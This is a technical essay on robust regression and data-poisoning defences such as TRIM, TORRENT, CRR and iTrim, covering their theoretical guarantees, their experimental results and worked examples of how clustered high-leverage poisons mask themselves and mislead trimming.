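With N = 375 points and d = 5 features, Nᵈ is about 7 trillion. With the house-price data's 275 features, it is about 10⁷⁰⁸, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ fits needed to try every subset of 300 points. Exact algorithms are practical with a single feature.

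Suggala and colleagues describe the general trimming problem as NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve many other problems for which no fast algorithm is known. This explains why defenders use approximations, though not every dataset is hard. Zuo (2022), in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator*, credits the estimator's popularity partly to fast approximate software, although none of the fast algorithms reviewed in *BSA* (2010) is certain to return the exact answer.

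### Guarantees for the loop itself

Bhatia, Jain and Kar proved a theorem about nearly the same loop three years before TRIM appeared. Their method, TORRENT, differs from TRIM in that it has no penalty, starts from a fit to all the data, and keeps a share 1 − β of the points. The defender chooses β, which must be at least the true poison share ε. The proof also works from any starting subset of the right size.

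The theorem assumes that the attacker sees the features, the true relationship and even the noise before deciding which recorded values to alter and by how much, but cannot alter the features.

The proof is easiest to follow without noise, when every clean point lies exactly on the true relationship. Let B be the overall size of the alterations still in the retained set, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares.

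1. Only alterations in the retained set can move the fit, so the error after refitting is at most proportional to B.
2. The retained set is no larger than the clean set and contains the best-fitting points, so its squared residuals cannot add up to more than those of the clean points. A large alteration can therefore survive only if the fit is bad enough to hide it.
3. Together, these two facts imply that each round multiplies B by at most η = (1 + √2)·Λ/λ.

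Λ and λ measure how strongly groups of points constrain the fit, using the same sums of (xᵢ·v)² as before. Λ is the largest sum for any group of βN points in any direction v, and λ is the smallest sum for any group of (1 − β)N points in any direction. If η is below 1, which requires Λ to be less than about 41% of λ, the remaining alterations shrink towards zero and the loop recovers the true parameters exactly.

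For normally distributed features and enough data, Bhatia and colleagues show that η is below 0.9 whenever β is below 1/65, or about 1.5%. With η at 0.9, 132 rounds shrink the alterations by a factor of a million. An average contributor to the Warfarin data supplied 1/59 of the records, so if one such contributor's records were all poisoned, the share would exceed the theorem's limit, even if the features were normally distributed.

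With noise, the guarantee is weaker. The parameter error is bounded only by a constant times σ, however much data there is, and Λ/λ has to be below 1/16 instead of 0.41. For normal features, the simpler of the two calculations puts the largest allowed share of poisoned points at only about one in a thousand. The finer calculation would probably allow a larger share, since in the noise-free case it gives 1/65 where the simpler one gives 1/190.

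These are the largest shares the proof covers, but the method may well work with larger ones. In simulations by Bhatia and colleagues, a version of TORRENT for data with many features recovered the true parameters with 70% of the recorded values altered. They could exceed the limit of one half only because they chose the altered points and the false values at random. An attacker who saw the data could have done far more damage with the same number of points.

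Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, analysed almost the same loop, again with only the responses corrupted. They assume that every large enough subset of the data constrains the fit well in all directions, that the noise has no heavy tails, and that the defender keeps fewer points than there are clean ones. They also require the share of clean points to exceed a threshold, which they don't specify. Under these assumptions, if the corrupted responses are arbitrary, each round at least halves the parameter error, up to a term of order σ.

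If the false values are random, the loop converges faster with each round. A better fit has smaller residuals on the clean points, so fewer random values happen to fall close enough to be kept. Some always do, however, and Shen and Sanghavi found that, because of them, the error stopped falling as they added data in simulations with 100 features and substantial noise.

They also considered data that mix several linear relationships, a case that would include an attacker whose points all lie on a line of their own. For such data, they prove only that the loop converges to the clean relationship if its starting estimate is close enough to that relationship, relative to its distance from the others. A defender who does not yet know the clean relationship cannot check this condition.

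### Attackers who have not seen the data

An error of order σ that never shrinks is disappointing, because ordinary least squares on clean data has an error of about σ√(d/N), which goes to zero as the dataset grows. Statisticians call an estimator consistent when its error goes to zero in this way. *Consistent Robust Regression* (Bhatia, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2017) achieves consistency by assuming a weaker attacker, called oblivious. This attacker chooses which points to alter and by how much, but these choices cannot depend on the features, the true relationship or the noise.

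CRR corrects suspicious points instead of dropping them. In each round, it computes the residuals of all the recorded values, treats the k largest as errors, subtracts them from the corresponding values, and refits on the whole dataset. In the first phase of the analysis, its estimate gets within order σ of the truth, much as TORRENT's does. In the second, the errors average out because the alterations are independent of everything else, and the bound falls to σ√(d/N), apart from logarithmic factors.

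The theorem requires normally distributed features, normal noise, and a k at least twice the true number of alterations. It tolerates a poison share of at most 1 in 20,000. (Suggala and colleagues put the limit for this method at 1 in 100, but the theorem states the smaller figure.) The Warfarin dataset has 5,700 patients, so the theorem would not cover even one false dose. "Consistent Robust Regression" says that the proof was written for readability rather than a sharp constant, and that CRR withstood a much larger share of poison in experiments.

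Suggala and colleagues raised the tolerated share to nearly 100%, still with an oblivious attacker and normal features. For noise without heavy tails, their error bound is roughly

σ/(1 − ε) · √(d/N)

again apart from logarithmic factors. They also extended the method to noise so heavy-tailed that it has no finite variance.

Regression can still recover the effects of features when most of the data are false, because an oblivious attacker adds something to the true value without knowing what that value is. If a clerk adds $50,000 to the prices of 90% of the houses, chosen at random, the altered prices still rise with floor area at the same rate. The changes obscure the general price level, which is the constant in the regression, and Suggala and colleagues note that they do not estimate it. Their result is therefore consistent with the limit of one half in the example without features, where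 the constant was the only thing to estimate.

Trimming a fixed number of points can fail in this setting. Suggala and colleagues give an example with one feature, a true slope of zero and no noise, in which an attacker raises 80% of the recorded values from 0 to 1. TORRENT is given this percentage and keeps the 20% of points that fit best. A sloping line through the origin reaches a height of 1 somewhere, and the altered points near that crossing have tiny residuals. From some starting slopes, TORRENT keeps those altered points along with clean ones near the origin, refits, and gets the same wrong slope again, even with a million points.

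Their own method, AdaCRR, instead sets the cutoff at a natural gap in the residuals. It sorts the residuals by size into bands, finds the first band that contains few points, and keeps everything below it. Within that band, it shifts the cutoff randomly for each point, which lets it escape bad fits like the one in the example. The theorem also assumes a fresh part of the dataset for every round and a rough estimate of the noise scale, which the authors concede may be hard to get.

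The tolerated share is 1 − C/log log N for some unspecified constant C. It approaches 100% very slowly, since log log N is about 2.2 for 5,700 points and 2.6 for a million. The formula therefore gives little idea of how much poisoning a dataset of ordinary size can withstand.

A bigger concern is that the assumption of an oblivious attacker fits deliberate poisoning badly. Bhatia and colleagues motivate it with faulty equipment, such as dead pixels in a camera, but a dishonest doctor knows the patients whose doses he or she falsifies. Even an attacker who enters 70 mg for everyone is not oblivious in this sense, because the alteration is 70 mg minus the true dose, which depends on the features.

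### False values and false features

TORRENT's condition depends on the features of every point, including altered ones. Under response-only corruption, all the features belong to real patients, so the condition can hold. But under full corruption, an attacker can make Λ arbitrarily large by inventing a single patient with extreme enough features. This pushes η above 1, and the proof fails at the refitting step because a few points could now move the fit a long way.

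The exact trimmed minimum is less vulnerable. The bound of 2√(L*/c) holds wherever the attacker puts the poisons, as long as the clean points are well spread and the attacker adds points without removing any. Full corruption is mainly a problem for the low-compute loop that is supposed to find this minimum.

Whether the attacker can remove points also matters. The attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' work only adds records. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) describes a stronger attacker, now standard in theoretical work, who sees the clean sample and then replaces any points up to a given share. In the Warfarin data, such an attacker could replace the records of the few real carriers of a rare variant with false ones. No analysis of the residuals could then recover the right dose for carriers.

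One might expect that honest features would also allow a much smaller error. Diakonikolas and colleagues worked out by how much, for normal features and noise. If the contaminated records can have any features and any values, the best achievable error is of order

σ(√(d/N) + ε)

If only the recorded values can be false, but the false values may depend on the features, it falls to

σ(√(d/N) + ε/√log(Nε²/d + e))

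where e is about 2.718. So in principle the error goes to zero as the data grow, even at a fixed poison share. The improvement is slow, however. With ten features and a poison share of 10%, the second term is 1.6 times smaller at 10,000 points and 2.6 times smaller at a million, leaving aside the constants that such formulas omit.

With one feature, their estimator achieves this by discarding the points near the centre and keeping those with extreme feature values. An error of a given size tilts the line less when the point is far from the centre, so the extreme points are the safest for estimating the slope. This reverses the usual advice to distrust extreme points, and it works only because the attacker cannot create any.

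With many features, their optimal estimator is computationally infeasible because it has to search through every direction. They also give strong evidence that no reasonably fast algorithm can achieve an error below order σε. In practice, then, the benefit of uncorrupted features is a simpler method rather than a smaller error. When only the responses are corrupted, an off-the-shelf method like Huber's already achieves an error of roughly σ(√(d/N) + ε), but when the features can be corrupted too, a single point can make it fail.

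Their result also qualifies a remark in the CRR paper, where Bhatia and colleagues doubted that consistency was possible against an attacker who sees the data. Their doubt is justified if the attacker, like TORRENT's, can choose which points to corrupt after seeing the noise. In the model that Diakonikolas and colleagues study, the records the attacker may falsify are selected at random, and the attacker chooses only the false values. This restriction makes consistency possible, though probably not with any fast algorithm.

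### Which assumptions recent work relaxes

Several results from 2025 and 2026 bring the theory closer to the full corruption that TRIM was meant to handle. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) describes a guarantee by Pensia and colleagues (2025) for least trimmed squares when both features and recorded values may be false. Their method filters out points by their features alone before trimming by residuals. This addresses the weakness in TORRENT's proof because it removes the invented patients whose features would give them too much influence on the fit.

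The conditions on the clean data have become milder as well. *RobustLDS* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis of least trimmed squares, Huber's method and least absolute deviations under full corruption. It requires noise with mean zero that is independent of the features. The features need not be normal, but they must have mean zero, equal variance in all directions and no correlation, and they must satisfy a condition called (4,2)-hypercontractivity. For every direction v, this means

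E[(x·v)⁴] ≤ K · (E[(x·v)²])²

for some constant K. Roughly, rare extreme values must not account for most of the variation in any direction. A normal distribution needs K = 3. A yes-or-no feature that is true for half the patients needs only K = 1 once centred, but one that is true for 1% of them needs K of about 98. So the condition allows rare variants in principle, though guarantees that depend on K are likely to be weak for them. That is the same difficulty as in the example with the two carriers.

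*Robustness Quantification* also proves its own bound for nonlinear models. The estimator averages only the losses that fall between two quantiles, and the bound holds even when the contamination depends on the clean sample, without a separate filter for features. The paper cites a slightly better bound for the linear case by Oliveira and Resende (2025), but their estimator remains very difficult to compute, even for linear regression.

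The table lists what a defender has to assume for each guarantee. The share ε is the poison share throughout.

| Assumptions | What they buy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer poisons than clean points; exact minimum | Error of at most L*/(1 − α) on some (1 − α)n clean points | Jagielski and colleagues |
| The same, plus clean points that stay well spread when any αn of them are missing; no penalty | Parameters within order σ, even under full corruption | Follows from the same proof |
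| Response-only corruption; well-spread features; ε below 1/65, or less with noise | The loop recovers the parameters exactly without noise, and to within order σ with noise | Bhatia and colleagues, on TORRENT |
| Response-only corruption; well-spread features; clean share above an unspecified threshold | The loop at least halves the error each round, down to order σ | Shen and Sanghavi |
| Oblivious response-only corruption; normal features and noise; ε up to 1/20,000 | Error of about σ√(d/N), which vanishes with more data | Bhatia and colleagues, on CRR |
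| Oblivious response-only corruption; normal features; a rough noise scale; random cutoffs | A vanishing error, with a tolerated share that approaches 100% in the limit | Suggala and colleagues |
| Full corruption; a filter on features before trimming | A guarantee for least trimmed squares despite false features | Pensia and colleagues, as described in *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* |

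## How well do residual filters do in tests when the poison share is known or guessed?

TRIM's proven bound covers only some of the clean points, so researchers need experiments to find out whether the method protects a real model. Three early studies tested TRIM or a similar method, and they seem to disagree about Huber's loss and whether a defender should overestimate the number of poisoned points. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in where the poisoned points lay and which data the researchers used to measure the error.

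### TRIM with the right number of poisons

Jagielski and colleagues used the Warfarin data, the house prices and loans from the platform Lending Club, for which the model predicts the interest rate. They took 1,400 records from each dataset, trained on a third, measured the error on another third, and averaged the results over five runs. Poison shares ranged from 4% to 20%, and they always gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points.

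Without a defence, at a poison share of 20%, the attack changed the dose predicted by a lasso model by at least 139% for half of the Warfarin patients. It harmed the loan model less, probably because the loans do not follow a linear pattern closely and the model's error was already high without poisoning.

The worst case for ridge regression was the house data. The comparison there included RONI (reject on negative impact), a method from spam filtering that drops a point if training on it makes the model worse on a small validation sample. Mean squared errors on the test data, as multiples of the clean model's error, were:

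| Defence | Error relative to the clean model |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Huber's loss | about 198 |
| RONI | about 71 |
| RANSAC | 4.7 |
| TRIM | about 1 |

Huber's loss raised the undefended model's error by a factor of 3.28. TRIM's error stayed within 1% of the clean error on all three datasets, except with lasso on the house data, where it was 6.4% lower. Since this error was measured on held-out records, trimming may have improved the model, perhaps by removing a few unusual sales. But with about 470 training records and five runs, the difference could also be chance.

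Knowing the number of poisoned points does not fully explain TRIM's lead, because RANSAC also used that number, accepting a model only if it had fewer outliers than there were poisoned points. A more important limitation is that the attack was designed to damage an undefended model, not to get past TRIM.

The tests also stopped at a poison share of 20%, which may be close to where TRIM starts to fail. In a synthetic example with one feature, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that TRIM missed some poisons once their share passed about 24%, even though it was given the true number. They suspect that so many poisons shift the fit until the clean points have errors as large as those of the poisons.

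### Why Huber's loss failed in one study and worked in another

Müller and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 26 datasets and seven regression methods, four of them linear. They gave the attacker a quarter of each dataset to work from, trained on 60% and tested on the remaining 15%. The amount of poison ranged from zero to 10%. (Going by their formula for the number of points to keep, these percentages are ratios of poisons to clean points, so 4% means a poison share of 3.8%.)

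Adding 4% poisoned points doubled the mean squared error of most models. On the Warfarin data, adding 2% reduced the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose by about a fifth. The table gives the mean absolute error in mg per week before and after applying iTrim, an iterative version of TRIM that estimates the number of poisoned points.

| Model | Clean data | With 2% poisons | Poisons, then iTrim |
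|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| Lasso | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 8.51 |
| Huber's loss | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Median of all seven models | 8.49 | 11.07 | 8.51 |

Filtering was barely necessary with Huber's loss, which had lower error with the poisoned points still in the data than the other three linear models had after trimming. The location of the poisoned points explains the apparent conflict with the house-price results.

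Jagielski and colleagues attribute the failure of Huber's loss and RANSAC to their attack points being inliers, similar in distribution to the clean data. I doubt this is the main reason. They also observed that the most effective poisons lie near the corners of the feature space, where every feature takes its smallest or largest allowed value, and Müller and colleagues point out that real records rarely lie there. Poisons there have high leverage, which Huber's loss does not limit.

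The poisons in the 2020 study had the features of real records, and only their recorded values were extreme. Each one therefore sat among clean points that contradicted it. Here the cap on residuals works as intended, and a rough calculation shows how well. With the usual cap of 1.345σ and poisons spread evenly among the clean points, 2% poisons all pulling the same way shift the fit by about

0.02 × 1.345σ / 0.82 ≈ 0.03σ

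where 0.82 is the share of clean points with residuals inside the cap. Under least squares, the same poisons at a distance of 10σ would shift it by about 0.2σ.

The small shift that remains does not go away with more data. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) proves, for the case without features, that Huber's estimator is inconsistent when the contamination is all on one side. At 2% contamination, the bias is too small to matter much.

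The smaller amount of poison probably also helped. But Huber's loss was one of only two methods in the study that remained robust as the amount rose to 10%, so the amount alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with 2018.

### When the error falls below that of the clean data

Wen and colleagues compared Proda with TRIM using 300 clean training points and only a few features. Both defences had lower errors than the clean data on all four datasets, as long as Proda's groups were large enough. With 20% poisons and the share known, Proda's mean squared error was 0.005 on the house data, against 0.03 for the clean data, and 0.003 on the Warfarin data, against 0.036.

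Wen and colleagues suggest that Proda also removes poor training points from the clean data and so helps the model generalise. But they measured the error on the points each defence kept, and removing the points with the largest residuals lowers that error even if none of them are poisoned.

Suppose the data are entirely clean, with normal noise, and a defender discards a share q of them. Let c be the cutoff, in units of σ, that exactly this share of residuals exceeds, and let φ(c) be the height of the standard normal curve at c. The variance of the residuals that remain, as a fraction of σ², is

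s² = 1 − 2cφ(c)/(1 − q)

For q = 20%, c is 1.28 and φ(c) is 0.175, which gives the 0.44 mentioned with TRIM's bound. The filter appears to have cut the error by more than half, although the data contained no poison and the model is no better.

When the share is known, an error below the clean error means that the defence did not separate the points perfectly, assuming that Wen and colleagues calculated both errors in the same way. The defence keeps exactly as many points as there are clean ones, so if it had removed every poison, the retained set would be the clean set and the two errors would be equal. A lower error therefore means that the defence kept some poisons, which may have been harmless, and removed the same number of clean points.

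The loan results show both effects. In these tests the defender assumed a poison share of 20% whatever the real share was. The third column shows what would happen if Proda removed all the poisons and made up the numbers with the worst-fitting clean points, assuming normal noise:

| Real poison share | Clean points removed | Expected error on retained points | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17% | 0.019 | 0.014 |
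| 12% | 9% | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| 20% | none | 0.038 | 0.028 |

The reported error and the expected error rise in a similar way as the real poison share grows. Most of the rise in reported error could therefore come from removing fewer clean points, and we can infer little from it about how well the model would predict new loans.

The bicycle data gave an even stranger result, an error of about 10⁻¹⁹. That is zero apart from rounding, so all 300 retained points would have to lie exactly on one linear formula. At least 225 of them must be clean, since there were only 75 poisoned points, and hourly bicycle rentals seem very unlikely to fit any formula that well.

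Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the error on held-out clean data, as in the other two studies. In an experiment, they can also count the poisoned points that the filter misses, because they know which points they added.

### Trimming too little and too much

To see what an underestimate costs, Wen and colleagues tried Proda with an assumed share of 10% when the real share was 20%:

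| Dataset | Clean | No defence | Assuming 10% | Assuming 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| Loans | 0.038 | 0.094 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Warfarin | 0.036 | 0.14 | 0.104 | 0.003 |

When the filter removed half as many points as there were poisons, the error fell by only about a quarter. These errors are again measured on the retained points, so they include the residuals of the surviving poisons as well as the harm to the fit. Slightly underestimating the poison share did little damage. With 12% poisons and an assumed share of 10%, the error on the house data was 0.032.

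Wen and colleagues conclude that the defender should assume a higher poison share than any realistic attack would reach, and that the main drawback is more computing time. Müller and colleagues, however, found that overestimating the share also increases error. They added 4% poisons to the Warfarin, loan and house data and ran TRIM with guesses from zero to 10%. The error on held-out data was lowest when the guess was right and rose when it was too low or too high. I think they are right about the harm from overestimating, because the defender cannot detect it from the error on retained points, which usually keeps falling as the defender discards more clean data.

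The cost can be larger than the number of discarded points suggests. Suppose the current fit is too high by a small amount. The points closest to it are then also too high on average, so refitting on them corrects only part of the mistake. With normal noise, the part corrected in each round is s², the same quantity as before. In a large clean dataset, the final trimmed fit is only as precise as an ordinary least-squares fit to a random share (1 − q)s² of the data:

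| Clean points discarded | Error on retained points, relative to σ² | Equivalent share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.79 | 76% |
| 10% | 0.62 | 56% |
| 20% | 0.44 | 35% |
| 40% | 0.21 | 13% |

A defender with thousands of records and five features can tolerate this loss. But the house data in Müller and colleagues' tests had about 880 training records and 248 features. Discarding a fifth of the clean records would leave only about as much information as 300 records provide, which is hardly enough to estimate 248 weights, although a penalty on large weights helps.

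Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested something close to the worst case. They varied the real poison share from zero to 45% but set TRIM, Proda and two other defences to reject 40% of the points throughout. The defended model was often worse than the undefended one. It would be natural to blame over-trimming, but TRIM and Proda mostly did well when there were few poisons, which is when they discarded the most clean data, and did worse when there were many. So a badly shifted reference fit probably did more of the damage. (Many of their attacks also used less conspicuous poisons.)

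Statisticians have long had to choose a trimming level without knowing the number of outliers. According to *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026), they still typically keep 75% of the data. By the formula above, this trimming alone would make a fit to clean data only as precise as one that used 28% of it. The second stage of least trimmed squares recovers most of that precision, but TRIM has no such stage, so a cautious guess reduces its precision more.

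A defender can sometimes estimate the maximum poison share from how the data was collected. Wen and colleagues suggest treating every record in a new submission as potentially malicious. In the Warfarin consortium, two dishonest contributors of average size would supply only about 3.4% of the records, so a defender worried about at most two would have no reason to discard 20%.

### Looking for the kink

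iTrim tries to read the number of poisons from the data. The defender chooses a maximum, and iTrim then works as follows:

1. Divide the range from zero to the maximum into equally spaced guesses.
2. Run TRIM with each guess and record the training loss on the points it keeps.
3. Take the first guess whose loss differs from the previous guess's loss by less than a threshold t.
4. Run TRIM once more with that guess and use the result.

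Müller and colleagues used six guesses from 0 to 14% and set t to 0.001, with all recorded values rescaled to between 0 and 1.

The rule works because each additional discarded point removes the largest remaining squared residual from the summed loss. The loss drops steeply while those residuals belong to obvious poisons, then slowly once only clean points are left, and the kink is where the slope changes. On the Warfarin data with 4% poisons, the kink appeared when 4% of points were discarded, which also gave the lowest test error.

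Across the 26 datasets, iTrim had consistently lower test errors than TRIM with the poison share fixed at a guess of 14%. The gap was largest when the true share was far below 14%, which is when TRIM discarded the most clean data.

As written, the rule trims slightly too much. If the guesses rise in steps of two percentage points and the data contain 4% poisons, the loss falls sharply up to 4% and changes little between 4% and 6%, so iTrim picks 6%. It can never pick zero, because the first guess has no earlier one to compare with. With the settings used in the tests, it would discard at least 2.7% of a completely clean dataset. That is still much better than discarding 12%, as a guess of 14% would.

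The larger problem is that a kink appears only if the poisons have much larger residuals than the clean points. Each step in the tests removed up to about 2.7% of the points. If these are poisons with residuals of size D, removing them lowers the mean squared error by about 0.027D². This exceeds the threshold of 0.001 only if D is above 0.19, or about a fifth of the full range of recorded values. Most models in the study had a clean mean squared error of around 0.003, or a σ of 0.055, so iTrim could detect poisons in these models only if they lay at least about 3.5σ from the fit.

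The poisons in these tests were much further away than that. Each poison's recorded value differed from the real value by at least half the range, or about 9σ for a typical model. The results show that iTrim can count poisons that lie far from the clean data. If there is no gap between the residuals of the poisons and those of the clean points, the loss curve bends gradually and has no kink for iTrim to find.

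Noisy data can also make the threshold fail. Wen and colleagues' house data, with only five features, had a clean mean squared error of 0.03. With normally distributed noise at that level, the first step lowers the loss by about 0.005 even without poisons, and every later step up to 14% lowers it by more than 0.001, so iTrim would find no guess that meets its condition.

Müller and colleagues report that iTrim performed comparably with thresholds t from 0.0001 to 0.05. The upper end of that range is puzzling, because at t = 0.05 iTrim would stop at the first step however many poisoned points there were. Residuals can hardly exceed 1 on their scale, so removing 2.7% of the points in one step can hardly lower the loss by more than about 0.03. A defender would be safer setting t from an estimate of the noise in the dataset.

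### Why cross-validation does not help

The usual way to choose a setting like the trimming level is cross-validation, which holds out part of the data, trains on the rest with each candidate setting, and picks the setting with the lowest held-out error. Müller and colleagues reject this because the held-out data will contain poisoned points too.

The example without features shows that this does more than add noise to the choice. Let 80% of the points be clean, with a value of 0, and 20% be poisons with a value of 10, in the training and held-out parts alike. A filter that removes all the poisons gives a fitted value of 0, and no filter gives 2. Their mean squared errors on the held-out part are:

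- perfect filter: 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 10² = 20
- no filter: 0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8² = 16

Cross-validation selects the poisoned model, and more data would not change this, because a model fitted to poisoned data predicts poisoned data best. The defender could trim the held-out errors before averaging them, but would have to decide how many to trim, which is the original problem. RONI's validation sample has the same weakness. A small set of records known to be clean would solve the problem, if the defender has one.

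### Methods that do not need the share

Another option, studied in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, is a version of trimming that adds a fixed penalty μ to the loss for each discarded point. For a given fit, discarding a point lowers the total loss exactly when its squared residual is larger than μ, so the number of discarded points depends on the data and can be zero.

The defender now has to choose μ. A sensible value depends on the noise scale, but poisoning also distorts estimates of that scale. Klooster and Nielsen show that two standard robust measures of spread, the interquartile range and the median absolute deviation, are inconsistent under contamination and typically too large. When they are too large, a cutoff based on them is too lenient.

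In theory, not knowing the poison share need not reduce accuracy much. Some algorithms reach their best accuracy only when given a tight upper limit on the corrupted share. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a general technique for converting these into algorithms that need no limit and are essentially as accurate. The technique's effect on TRIM is less clear, because TRIM has no proven accuracy over all the clean data for the conversion to preserve.

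Experiments on a simpler problem, estimating the mean of high-dimensional data, are also encouraging. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true corruption at 20% and varied the assumed level from 1% to 46%. Most of the estimators did almost equally well throughout, but one got worse when the assumed level was too low. One of the filters uses the assumed level only to decide how many points to remove per round and continues until a separate test no longer detects corruption, so a low guess just makes it run for more rounds. TRIM has no comparable test to make up for a wrong guess.

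## Can poisoned points pull the fit until their own residuals are small?

Yes, and under least squares a single poisoned point can do this. In the six-point example, the clean points lie on y = x from x = 0 to x = 4, and the poisoned point lies eight units above the line at x = 2, where trimming caught it easily. If the poisoned point is instead eight units above the line at x = 20, least squares gives roughly y = 1.43x − 0.81. This fit passes within 0.24 of the poisoned point and misses four of the five clean points by more than that. A defender who drops the point with the largest residual deletes the clean point at (4,4).

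### Leverage

Under least squares, each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the recorded values. Write X for the matrix with one row of features per training point, plus a column of ones for the constant, and y for the list of recorded values. The list of fitted values is then

ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

The statistician John Tukey named H the hat matrix, because it turns y into ŷ ("y-hat"). As Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, explain, the entry hᵢⱼ is the amount by which the fitted value of point i moves when the recorded value of point j rises by one. The diagonal entry hᵢᵢ, or hᵢ for short, is the point's leverage. It depends only on the features, so a defender can compute it without looking at any recorded value. For a straight line and N training points,

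hᵢ = 1/N + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σₖ(xₖ − x̄)²

Each point's leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages sum to the number of fitted parameters, which is d + 1 for d features and a constant. The average over N points is therefore (d + 1)/N, and Hoaglin and Welsch suggest paying attention to any point with more than twice the average.

If an attacker raises one recorded value by δ, the fitted value at that point rises by hδ, where h is the point's leverage, so the residual changes by only (1 − h)δ. In the six-point example, the attacker shifts one value by eight units. When that point is at x = 2, its leverage is 1/6, and five sixths of the shift appears in its residual. At x = 20, its leverage is 0.97, and only 3% of the shift appears.

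A defender can correct for a single point's leverage, h, by dividing its residual by 1 − h. This gives the residual the point would have if the model had been fitted without it. In Hoaglin and Welsch's example, which uses the strength of ten wooden beams, beam 4 has a leverage of 0.604 and a residual of only −0.167, but its residual is about −0.42 when the model is fitted to the other nine beams. For the poison at x = 20, the correction recovers the full eight units.

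### Masking and swamping

The correction stops working when poisons come in groups. Suppose p poisons have identical features, and the attacker has shifted all their recorded values by δ from the clean relationship. If each has leverage h, the hat-matrix entry that links any two of them is also h. The fitted value at their position moves by hδ for each poison, or phδ altogether. Apart from noise, each poison keeps a residual of

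(1 − ph)δ

This effect, in which poisoned points hide one another, is called masking. Leaving one out hardly helps because the other p − 1 still hold the fit in place. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) adds that the remaining outliers can inflate the estimated noise scale, which makes the omitted point look even more ordinary.

The same shift in the fit also inflates the residuals of clean points, which is called swamping. A clean point at the poisons' position gets a residual of size phδ, which is larger than every poison's residual once ph passes one half. In the example without features, every point has leverage 1/N, so ph equals the poison share ε, and the clean point's residual becomes the larger one when ε passes 50%. With features, ph can pass one half at a much lower poison share.

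How soon it does so depends on how tightly the clean data constrain the fit at the poisons' position. Let x be the poisons' features, including the 1 for the constant, let X_c contain the clean rows only, and define

g = xᵀ(X_cᵀX_c)⁻¹x

Then h = g/(1 + pg), and each poison's residual is

δ / (1 + pg)

The quantity g is small in the middle of the clean data and grows with the square of the distance from it. The poisoned points' residuals therefore shrink as the points become more numerous or lie further out.

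Masking also happens without an attacker, as in the survey of the night sky. Rousseeuw and Hubert give a smaller example with 47 stars, most of which follow a trend of brightness rising with temperature. Four cool, very bright giants make up under 9% of the data, yet they make the least-squares line slope downwards, and their residuals are no larger than those of some ordinary stars.

### A cluster at the edge of the data

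The following example can be worked out in full. Take n clean points exactly on the line y = 0, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and put p poisons at x = 1, y = δ. The clean x values average zero and their squares add up to about n/3, so at x = 1

g = 1/n + 1/(n/3) = 4/n

Each poison then has a residual of

nδ / (n + 4p)

A clean point at position x has a residual of size pδ·|1 + 3x| / (n + 4p). The largest is at x = 1, next to the poisons:

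4pδ / (n + 4p)

The two are equal when n = 4p, meaning 20% of the points are poisoned. Above that share, no cutoff separates all the poisons from all the clean points. The distance δ cancels out, so making the poisons more extreme does not make them easier to rank.

The root mean square of the clean residuals is 2pδ/(n + 4p). It rises with the share of poisoned points and equals the poisoned points' residuals when n = 2p, which means one third of all points are poisoned. At that share, a third of the clean points already have larger residuals than any poisoned point.

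More features make this worse. With d independent features, each spread evenly over [−1, 1], and the poisons at the corner where every feature equals 1, g is about (1 + 3d)/n. The clean root mean square then catches up when p = n/√(1 + 3d), as long as there are many more clean points than features:

| Features | Poison share at which typical clean residuals match the poisons' |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
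| 5 | 20% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 100 | 5% |

This may be one reason why Jagielski and colleagues found that the most damaging poisons lie near the corners of the feature space.

### Trimming in the wrong direction

When n = 75, p = 25 and δ = 10, with the clean points at the midpoints of 75 equal intervals, least squares on all 100 points gives y = 1.43 + 4.29x. Every poisoned point has a residual of 4.29, while the clean points near x = 1 have residuals of up to about 5.7. Thirteen clean points, about one in six, have larger residuals than the poisoned points.

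The usual diagnostics don't reveal the problem. Each poison has a leverage of 0.023, barely above the average of 0.02 and well below the warning level of 0.04. 25 points with identical features can never exceed that level, because their leverages sum to at most 1. Leaving out one poison raises its residual only from 4.29 to 4.39. Measured against the noise scale estimated from the other 99 points, that is a score of 1.3, well below the customary cutoff of 2.5.

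Suppose the defender knows that there are 25 poisons, trims the 25 points with the largest residuals, refits on the other 75, and repeats. The first trim removes the 13 swamped clean points and 12 of the poisons. This looks like progress, but the clean points it removed were the ones holding the line down at the right-hand end. The table shows what happens next:

| Fit | Fitted line | Poison residual | Clean points with larger residuals | Poisons kept by the next trim | Sum of squares on the points fitted |
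|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all points) | 1.43 + 4.29x | 4.29 | 13 | 13 | 1,071 |
| 2 | 1.60 + 4.36x | 4.04 | 17 | 17 | 525 |
| 3 | 2.00 + 5.15x | 2.85 | 33 | 25 | 485 |
| 4 | 2.67 + 6.00x | 1.33 | 59 | 25 | 333 |

The second trim keeps more poisons than the first, and the third keeps all of them. The retained set stops changing after the fourth fit, and it contains every poison and none of the 25 rightmost clean points. The final model's mean squared error over all the clean points is 19.1, compared with 8.2 for the model with no defence.

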